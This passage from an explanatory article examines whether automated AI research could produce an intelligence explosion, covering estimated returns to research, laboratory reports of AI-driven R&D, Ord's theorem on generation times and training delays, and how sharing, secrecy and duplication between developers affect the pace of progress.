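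With fixed staff and chips, progress accelerates in the long run only if the returns on both efficiency and capability are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more and more output on the automated tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In the efficiency estimate, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at frontier laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent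 of its growth to software. Tadepalli infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do.

That inference is the weakest part of the calculation, because research at a laboratory may include many more long and poorly defined tasks than METR's suite of 96 test tasks. Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more secure, since efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of simulations. But that finding also relies on the capability estimate.

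Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's objection. Its most useful result may be that the speed of efficiency progress is worth measuring. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where that progress is slowest, but in 85 per cent of the fifth where it is fastest.

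The tasks that AI can't yet do needn't stop the loop. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. Smarter AI systems may also add more to research effort than the simple growth law assumes, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, as Chan and colleagues point out. If so, the true r would be higher.

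### What the laboratories report

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In an unusually detailed exercise, Anthropic estimated that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic figures reported by Cunningham and colleagues show that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in a comparison of research decisions.

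These figures show that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger if AI also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if checking its output takes time. Producing eight times as much code also doesn't make progress eight times as fast, because the extra code may be longer or less important, and the laboratory still has to wait for experiments.

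The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported has similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Even a correct figure would be hard to convert into a pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that making staff about five times as fast would be enough. A fourfold gain would almost double the pace of progress if that guess is right, but would help only a little if Anthropic's estimate is.

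Measuring the pace directly is a better test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this using internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

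METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

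This is the best evidence so far that the loop is having a large effect inside a laboratory. It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a single increase in pace can have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best index score had nearly doubled once before, in April 2024, around when laboratories began to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace even if the laboratory stopped adding staff and chips, but the leading laboratories have been adding both quickly.

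## Do delays inside the loop prevent an explosion or only slow it?

Even a laboratory that shares nothing needs time to apply its discoveries to its own research. Before a better training method can help find the next one, the laboratory has to run experiments to check that the method works at scale, train a new model with it, test the model, and release it to its own staff and AI agents.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, it is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

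The simple growth law for fully automated research sets the generation time to zero. Ord argues that infinite growth at a definite date depends on this assumption. A realistic delay probably prevents infinite growth, but growth can still be extremely fast.

### How long the loop takes

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill give rough figures for these delays in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe three loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips.

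| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delays | Chance that this loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI laboratories | About three months to train a new leading model; less for improvements made after training | 50 per cent |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print a stock of chips | 65 per cent |
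| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build new factories | 80 per cent |

The percentages are very rough and leave aside regulation and other human obstacles, but on these estimates the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, and better designs add to that. In software, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas might cancel out the extra effort. The length of a delay is therefore a better guide to how suddenly an explosion could start than to whether one could happen. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, the two faster loops are too weak to accelerate. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after AI and robots have greatly expanded chip production.

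The delays could shorten or lengthen as AI improves. Factories can often start printing a new chip design at once, whereas ASML has to build its new machines and chipmakers have to install them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect developers to start with the improvements that help soonest, then use the resulting AI to shorten the slower steps. But some steps might get slower or more expensive. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, warns that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner, and that the rising cost of validating new systems may hold back growth.

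### Why a fixed delay rules out a singularity

Continuous equations are often a good approximation even when the real process moves in steps. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps, but each lasts only about a tenth of a second, so we often don't notice them. The steps in AI research can last for months, and the usual models smooth them out too. Ord cites *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) as an example of this approach. Its simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere.

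He counts trips round the loop instead. Let Aₙ be the AI's capability after n trips, and let Tₙ be the time the nth trip takes. Each trip adds a finite amount of capability, which can depend on how capable the AI already is. If every Tₙ is three months, the AI completes forty trips in a decade, and forty finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large they are. The same argument works if Tₙ varies, as long as it never falls below some fixed minimum greater than zero.

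Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and each trip adds the square of the current level. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With three-month trips, that is a three-million-fold increase in fifteen months. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after just three months, so the delay makes a big difference to the mathematics without making growth remotely slow. (The example is generous. In the continuous growth law, Chan and colleagues' average estimates imply that the increase in A per month rises with A to the power of 1.39, not 2.)

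Ord points out that monthly growth could go from 10 per cent to 20 to 30, and continue in this pattern forever, without capability becoming infinite at any date. An observer who saw those figures might still conclude that a singularity was coming, because in the standard equations a growth rate that keeps rising always leads to one.

### Ord's theorem

To reach infinity by a definite date, the laboratory would have to complete infinitely many trips before it. The trips would therefore have to get shorter and shorter, and even that might not be enough. If they take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length still grows without limit. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

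T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Here ΔAₙ is the gain in capability from one trip. In words, the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, and the gains must eventually add up to more than any fixed limit.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth trip around the loop takes time proportional to 1/n, there is no singularity, even if each trip multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. But a singularity does occur if trip times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to capability. In this framework, a singularity depends almost entirely on shortening the loop, and the gains per trip can even shrink, provided they don't shrink too quickly.

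The theorem classifies growth by what happens in the limit, which is a poor guide to what a decade would be like. If successive trips around the loop took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the schedule would fail Ord's condition, but a laboratory would still complete about 12,000 trips in ten years, and the last would take about 43 minutes.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

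The best-known example of a shrinking generation time comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Ord's simplified version starts with computing speeds that double in two years. AI researchers who run on the faster computers then work twice as fast, so they produce the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

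Both of Ord's conditions hold, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations still take a finite total time, but if it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used continuous equations in which the cost of computing halved every four years at first. The equations reached infinity after about five years with heavy spending on AI and after more than twenty with light spending. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down near that point, though he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in the eleven years of his middle case. The example assumes that each doubling takes the same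 amount of work. In practice, faster chips have needed ever more researchers and capital.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, as before, and every later one takes 0.25 years. At the end of year four, computing speed is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. After that it doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. Growth is now exponential, but at eight times the original pace of one doubling every two years.

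The result depends heavily on how long the floor is. With a floor of one month, growth settles at twelve doublings a year, or 24 times the original pace. With a floor of one year, it settles at one doubling a year, which is only twice the original pace and hardly an explosion.

Ord thinks some floor on generation time is particularly likely. He describes a plausible sequence in which automation cuts generation times from human speeds to machine speeds, and growth accelerates as they fall. Once they stop falling, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off. This sequence assumes that each trip multiplies capability by about the same factor. If the factor kept rising, growth would keep accelerating despite the floor, as in the squaring example.

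### A fixed delay in the growth law

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put a delay directly into the growth law. In their model, the AI workforce at time t depends on the software that the laboratory had a time D earlier, because an idea helps with research only after deployment. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software it has now:

increase in A per unit of time = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [k · A(t−D)]^λ

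They prove that any fixed delay above zero prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time, for every value of r. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in each period of length D, so the logarithm itself grows exponentially. In ordinary exponential growth, the logarithm increases by a constant amount each year.

Li and colleagues use r = 1.386, from Chan and colleagues' central estimates. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A is multiplied by 1.386 four times a year, which makes it about 3.7 times larger, while with a one-year delay it is multiplied by 1.386 only once. If A starts at 10¹⁰, a year later it would be about 10³⁷ with the short delay and about 10¹⁴ with the long one. Real software would probably never get that far, since Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate, with large uncertainty, that it could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude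 before hitting physical limits.

What happens in the first few years is more relevant. Li and colleagues start the model at a pace equivalent to one doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months. Without a delay, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months, or after 19 months if the first doubling takes exactly 4.5 months. Solving their equation numerically from the same starting pace, but with a three-month delay, gives roughly the following:

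| Time since full automation | No delay | Three-month delay | Steady doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26-fold | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| 2 years | Model has broken down | 50-fold | 40-fold |
| 3 years | Model has broken down | 5,000-fold | 260-fold |

A three-month delay hides the acceleration for most of two years. This is partly because the calculation assumes that the software didn't improve in the three months before the start, which keeps the AI workforce the same size for the first three months. Even so, adding this short delay to a calculation that would otherwise reach infinity in the second year makes growth look unremarkable until the third.

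Li and colleagues warn that their figures are "not forecasts of AI development". The model holds r constant and leaves out shortages of chips and data. The date also depends on how progress arrives. If there is no delay and progress comes as occasional discoveries that each double efficiency, rather than as a stream of small ones, the 90 per cent range for the date runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months.

Their proof also requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so it doesn't cover a laboratory where some improvements take effect at once while others wait for the next model. Ord's argument covers part of this gap, because even a quick improvement takes some time to make and install. Quick improvements would lower the minimum generation time, perhaps from months to days, but any minimum above zero rules out a singularity. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*,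 similarly finds that a delay limits the speed of self-amplifying progress but doesn't change the threshold for it.

### Is a delayed explosion harmless?

These results rule out only infinite growth. If the delay is short enough, years of progress could still be compressed into months, so an intelligence explosion could still happen and could be hard to manage.

Ord makes this point about his own theorem, warning that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers. The three-month floor in Solomonoff's example allows eight years of progress every year, which is close to that. Solomonoff also worried about a finite speed-up, and asked readers to imagine the main inventions of the previous century, from cars and aeroplanes to nuclear weapons and large computers, all arriving in a single year.

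A long generation time doesn't guarantee gradual change either. In the squaring example, capability stays at 42 for three months and then jumps to 1,806. Ord worries that larger jumps between releases would keep society from learning from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. He also expects faster AI development to outpace safety research, deliberation inside the company and public understanding. For both reasons, a laboratory that releases a vastly better model once a year could be more dangerous than one that releases a slightly better model every month.

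Delay does help if it is long compared with the time people need to respond, and people can impose some of it deliberately. Ord thinks the dangers might justify restrictions such as enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability, and limits on how much capability can rise in a month. A required pause between generations would work like the floor in Solomonoff's example. Its effect on the pace would depend on its length and on how much better each generation was than the last.

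### Can a laboratory shorten training?

Training is the main delay in the software loop, so the floor depends largely on how short a training run can get. Davidson examined this in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A laboratory that has halved the computation needed for a given capability can train for the usual three months and get a better model, or get an equally good model in half the time. The second choice speeds up the loop but gives up the gain in capability.

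Davidson estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the laboratory also has to halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The effect is bigger when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

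A toy model in the same note gives a much longer delay. It starts when AI has just taken over all the research. The initial training run took 100 days, and software efficiency is doubling about once a month. The laboratory splits its training compute equally between looking for better algorithms and continually retraining its AI. In a case where the pace doubles with every three doublings of efficiency, AI capability becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the initial training run took only 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months.

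The two estimates differ because the 20 per cent figure is for a laboratory that has already been shortening its training runs as progress sped up, while in the toy model full automation arrives when training still takes about three months. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle to a sudden takeoff than to a gradual one. Davidson concludes that if training still takes three months when the explosion starts, it is unlikely to last less than ten months unless the laboratory can get large gains without retraining.

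Capability can still become infinite in the toy model because nothing stops retraining from getting ever more effective, but Ord expects training times to reach a limit, which would end this kind of growth early. The 20 per cent estimate also assumes that a run with half the computation can finish in half the time. If too many of the steps have to happen in order, as Trammell suggests some must, the delay could be much longer. Davidson's simple analysis may also overstate the delay, because it treats research and training as separate stages, whereas a real laboratory can keep looking for better methods while its next model trains.

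### Improving a model without retraining it

A laboratory can also improve the model it already has by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts, giving it better tools, or redesigning its scaffold, the software that lets it work as an agent. Reducing the compute needed to run the model immediately lets the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Eth and Davidson likewise conclude that workarounds could allow a runaway loop even though training a model from scratch takes months.

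Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that a laboratory could implement and test some of these improvements in a day, and cite estimates that selected improvements are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. A thirtyfold gain is about five doublings. If these count the same as other software gains, Davidson's central estimate implies that they would double the pace of progress once. That is a large effect for improvements that don't require a new model, but an explosion would need many more gains like it.

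Quick improvements made without training a new model would probably not keep coming. Ord considers an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold while the underlying model stays the same. Each redesign might take seconds, but the agent would probably soon run out of useful changes, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also expect diminishing returns, after which the time needed to train new models would limit progress again. Progress might therefore be fast just after each training run, then slow down until the next model is ready. The average pace would then depend on how much a laboratory could improve each model's performance between training runs, as well as on how long training took.

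Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of a model and for the reinforcement learning that follows, to find out how close they are to any floor on that time. The more familiar doubling time can't show this because it depends on both the length of a trip around the loop and the size of the gain. If successive three-month trips multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time would fall from three months to about three weeks, while the generation time would stay at three months.

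## Does sharing between developers speed up an explosion?

A laboratory whose own feedback is too weak to accelerate its progress could still be part of an explosion if it learns enough from its rivals. A rival's paper or a new employee who remembers which ideas failed elsewhere can save it months of experiments. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes the general mechanism: shared methods and results reduce the work each contributor has to repeat, so progress can speed up even while each further improvement takes more effort. But a laboratory that can't keep its discoveries to itself may have less reason to fund the research.

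### Adding rivals to the growth law

The growth law can include spillover as one more factor:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β) · W^φ

A and L now belong to a single laboratory, and W is its rivals' knowledge, measured by their software efficiency. The exponent φ (phi) shows how much that knowledge helps. If φ is 0.5, doubling the rivals' knowledge makes the laboratory's research about 1.4 times as productive. The law does not distinguish between copying a whole training method and only learning that some approach is a dead end.

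When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L = kA. If the laboratory is cut off from its rivals, W stops changing and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β, as in the simple model. If several equal laboratories share everything, their efficiency rises together and W rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−β), so progress accelerates if λ + φ exceeds β.

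Sharing therefore determines whether progress accelerates only when β lies between λ and λ + φ. A laboratory with λ above β accelerates with or without rivals, and if λ + φ is below β, progress slows even with full sharing.

This affects how to read the historical estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose that efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles. The measured r is then ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58, which looks comfortably above the threshold of 1. But if the laboratories were learning from one another during those years, rivals' discoveries offset part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and steady growth in the extended law gives:

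measured r = λ / (β − φ)

If φ is half of β, then λ/β is half the measured figure, about 0.79. Progress in an isolated laboratory would then keep slowing, even though the record seems to point to an explosion. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency in isolation takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and after ten doublings progress has slowed to a quarter of its starting pace. With full sharing, each doubling takes 18 per cent less time than the last, and after ten doublings progress is more than seven times as fast as at the start.

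These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured φ and half of β is just a convenient value. If the measured r is 1.58, an isolated laboratory falls below the threshold once φ is more than about 37 per cent of β. For the central estimates of r from past AI research, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, that cutoff is between 17 and 47 per cent. If the measured r is exactly 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, any past spillover would put an isolated laboratory below the threshold.

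The measured r is still correct for a field that keeps sharing as much as it did in the past, because it exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ exceeds β. It may be too high for a laboratory that stops learning from others, but people often use it to predict an explosion inside one secretive company.

Estimating φ precisely would require data on individual laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, their spending on each research input and the share of technical advances that AI produced. A record of where each advance came from would also help. A laboratory could train a small model without any method first found elsewhere and measure how much efficiency it lost, but this would exaggerate the value of spillover, since the laboratory would eventually have found some of those methods itself. When comparing laboratories over the years,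 it is hard to separate the effects of W and A because all the laboratories' efficiency has risen together. The most useful evidence would come from sudden breaks, such as a laboratory losing access to its rivals' work while its staff and chips stayed the same.

The extended law also separates the amount of sharing from its speed. Suppose each laboratory learns of its rivals' discoveries after a fixed lag. The condition for acceleration stays the same, because the knowledge still arrives. If λ is below β, so that the laboratories depend on one another, the lag acts like any other fixed delay in the loop. With the numbers above, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of about 2.4 over each period equal to the lag. Even an explosion that needs spillover can therefore happen however long the lag is, but it would be far faster with a three-month lag than with a one-year lag.

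### A group can amplify what no member can

The extended law assumes equal laboratories that share equally. Burtsev handles unequal ones, using a "reproduction number" like the one in epidemiology, which counts how many new infections each case causes. For a single developer it is:

R = χ · a / σ

The gain *a* measures how much a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing limited the effect. The fraction χ (chi), between 0 and 1, is the share of that boost that survives testing, integration and training into the next system. χ is low in a laboratory that has no means of checking its AI's good ideas, but it can be high in one with many human researchers if they evaluate the AI's work efficiently. The hardness σ (sigma) measures how quickly research gets more difficult as capability rises.

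The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress but doesn't change R. In the growth law for fully automated research, a is λ, χ is 1 and σ is β, so R equals r.

For a group, Burtsev uses a matrix with one row and one column for each developer. The diagonal entries are the developers' own reproduction numbers, and every other entry measures how much an improvement at one developer adds to another's research. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which an improvement's total effect eventually multiplies each round. Burtsev proves that, when transfers have no delay, the group amplifies improvements if this number is above 1, even if every developer's own number is below 1.

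Take two laboratories, X and Y. Each has a reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on 0.4 of its improvements to the other. X makes an improvement of size 1:

| Round | Effect at X | Effect at Y | Total | Effect at X with no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 | 0.03 |

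The total grows by a factor of 1.1 (0.7 plus 0.4) per round. Without sharing, the improvement has almost no further effect after ten rounds. X's advantage over Y also disappears within a few rounds, so this is a distributed explosion. The earlier example works the same way, since 0.79 inside each of two laboratories plus 0.5 between them gives a group number of 1.29.

Sharing raises the group number only if transfers run in both directions. If Y learns from X but X learns nothing from Y, the group number stays at 0.7, however much Y learns. For two laboratories with equal internal strength, the group number is that strength plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. With a transfer of 0.8 from X to Y and only 0.05 back, the group number is 0.9, and the improvement still dies away. Leaking secrets to followers therefore does little to speed up a leader unless the followers discover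 things that it can use.

Davidson and colleagues reach a similar result for fields of research. Automating research can offset diminishing returns when progress in one sector, such as software, contributes to progress in another. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough.

Burtsev also works out how fast the amplification can go. When a laboratory has so much research capacity that the development cycle is the only thing holding it back, the effect of an improvement grows at a rate of:

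ln(R) / τ

where τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement returns as better research. An improvement can multiply by R only once per delay, and extra researchers can't change that. With R at 1.1 and a delay of six months, its effect grows by 21 per cent a year. A single laboratory with an R of only 1.05 would do slightly better if its delay were three months. Sharing may therefore raise R and still fail to speed things up, if waiting for other developers' results makes the whole loop much slower.

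### Closed, open and competing developers

Burtsev simulates three hypothetical arrangements, each with three developers. The simulations start in 2026 and run until the first developer reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and then superintelligence. Research effort is measured relative to a reference level of 1.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
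|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number inside each developer | Leader at 1.00, others below 1 | All below 1 | All below 1 |
| Transfer between developers | Weak | Strong | Uneven; group number about 1.15 |
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |
| Years to AGI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Years from AGI to superintelligence | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Global competition reaches AGI first because the rival blocs put in the most effort. But the open ecosystem reaches superintelligence first, after 12.6 years, compared with 13.4 for global competition and 16.5 for the closed laboratories.

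The open and closed developers differ in effort and delay as well as sharing, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. But the open ecosystem is at a disadvantage on both, with less effort and a longer delay, and still finishes almost four years earlier. The comparison with global competition is harder to interpret. The competing blocs have 50 per cent more effort than the open developers, but their delay is twice as long and their links are weaker, and the published totals don't show how much each difference matters.

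Burtsev chose all the strengths of feedback and transfer to illustrate different mechanisms, and says that no direct evidence yet establishes their values. The dates are equally artificial, because they depend on a version of the model without AI feedback that reaches AGI in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and on placing AGI at 50 per cent and superintelligence at 80 per cent of the way to the limit of the current research paradigm. In the model, research gets steeply harder near that limit, which eventually brings every reproduction number below 1. The scenarios show that strong sharing can outweigh a moderate loss of effort and speed, but they can't show whether real sharing is that strong.

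They also leave out any effect of openness on developers' willingness to do research, because Burtsev sets the effort levels by hand. The pace in this model is nearly proportional to effort, so effort in the open ecosystem could fall from 0.8 to about 0.6 before superintelligence arrived as late as it does with closed laboratories. If openness halved developers' effort, superintelligence would arrive sooner with closed laboratories in this model.

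### What secrecy pays for

Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argue that innovators need a temporary monopoly, protected by a patent or a trade secret, to recover the cost of their research. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that growth in such economic models has to be slow enough for each innovation to recover its cost before the next one replaces it. He saw a possible example in the market for language models, where companies spend heavily on better models, but a competitor soon releases an even better one and customers quickly switch.

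Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million to find a training method, which then brings in an extra $100 million a month until rivals have it too. The research is profitable if rivals take more than six months to catch up. If they always catch up after four months, the laboratory loses $200 million on each discovery, and it would stop looking for new methods if it cared only about these sales.

During an explosion, AI researchers could make the method cheaper to find, but they would also find its replacement sooner. If the cost and useful life of a discovery both fell tenfold, research would be as profitable as before. If useful life fell faster than cost, research could become less profitable just as the ability to do it grew rapidly.

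But a laboratory has other reasons to keep going. It can use a new method in its own research, and its investors are betting on much later profits. If he has to pick one, Trammell himself thinks the account behind the growth law, in which a shortage of research inputs holds back progress, is closer to the truth than the Schumpeterian one.

The older debate about competition also gives secrecy only partial support. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that, under certain assumptions, a competitive firm gains more from an innovation than a monopolist that already earns high profits. ITIF's *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from a technology policy think tank, reports that innovation in practice tends to rise with market concentration up to a point and then fall, so a few large firms often innovate more than many small ones or a monopolist. That pattern would favour some protection for discoveries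 but not complete control by one company. However, it comes from ordinary industries and doesn't show how long a secret has to last.

Imitation could be especially bad for incentives. A rival can send a leading model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Moonshot AI has neither confirmed nor denied that its Kimi K3 model was trained on such data.

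If distillation works well, it cuts the leader's reward without helping the leader's research, much like the one-way leak from X to Y. But laboratories slow down or block accounts that appear to be extracting data. Training on a model's answers also doesn't teach the copy how to recover from its own mistakes, so its performance tends to degrade over long tasks. A leader in long agentic work, which includes much of AI research, may therefore keep more of its advantage than a leader in answering short questions.

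### Researchers who cannot leave

Employees carry knowledge between companies, and some leave to start competitors. Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025), in *Born Different*, estimated how this affects growth using American patents from 1976 to 2006. They studied "spinouts", new patenting firms whose early inventors had worked for another innovating company. Spinouts produced more and better patents than other new firms, especially when they came from technological leaders. When an inventor left, the former employer's innovation fell by about 13 percentage points in the calibrated model and took about five years to recover.

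In Baslandze and Vardishvili's model, preventing all spinouts would lower economic growth by 0.33 percentage points. Keeping the spinouts but removing the harm to their former employers would raise it by 0.22 points. Sharing through staff therefore harms the firms that fund research, but its benefits are larger. Abolishing the non-compete agreements that stop employees from joining or founding rivals would add 0.10 points to growth in the model.

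AI systems doing research would presumably not leave their company. Trammell notes that some growth models imply this would help technological development "tremendously", since a company could expand its research without training its future competitors. Baslandze and Vardishvili's results suggest the opposite. A workforce that never leaves resembles their case with no spinouts, in which employers keep their inventors but the economy loses its best new firms, and growth falls.

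Their result may not carry over to a laboratory whose researchers are AI systems. A spinout is valuable partly because it gives a talented team a new place to work on its ideas. A laboratory that can copy its researchers could set up a thousand such teams without losing anyone, although it would still decide which ideas they pursued. Human employees could also keep taking methods to rivals as long as they understood those methods. Automation would probably make this gradually less common, as fewer people at each laboratory knew how its systems worked.

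### Running the same race

Secrecy protects the reward for research, but it also leads rivals to repeat one another's work. Trammell points out that two copies of a paper describing the same algorithm are worth no more than one. If five equal laboratories secretly make the same discoveries in the same order, the world funds five research programmes and gets the progress of one. If they divided the work perfectly, effective research effort would be five times as large and, with λ at 0.79, progress would be about 3.6 times as fast.

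Better coordination could add at most that much in this example, and publishing finished results would achieve only part of it. A paper can stop a rival from starting the same experiment, but it comes too late if the rival is already running it. To prevent that duplication, laboratories would have to share their plans, which are worth even more to a competitor than their results. A better division of labour would also raise the pace only once and, unlike a larger φ, wouldn't change whether progress kept accelerating.

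Competition can make duplication profitable. In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines that without Amazon, people would shop at Walmart and be only slightly worse off. Amazon might still find it worthwhile to spend billions on winning those customers. The winner finishes a moment earlier, but both companies "run almost the entire race". Trammell draws on work by the economist James Bessen, who argues that new research increasingly takes business from earlier research, though Trammell isn't sure Bessen is entirely right.

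In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell considers an extreme case of how much faster research could go if nobody had to reinvent anything. Some growth models imply that companies waste enormous effort on slightly different products because each needs its own monopoly. If so, AI researchers could produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago.

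Trammell thinks this is much less plausible than the alternative, that adding researchers to an existing product soon stops helping. In his working paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), he calculates that, under the standard assumptions of these models, permanently cutting the variety of goods to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in consumption. He takes that as a reason to doubt that growth has failed to accelerate mainly because research is spread over ever more products. The waste from duplication may be large, but ending it would probably yield far less than the equivalent of a hundredfold rise in consumption.

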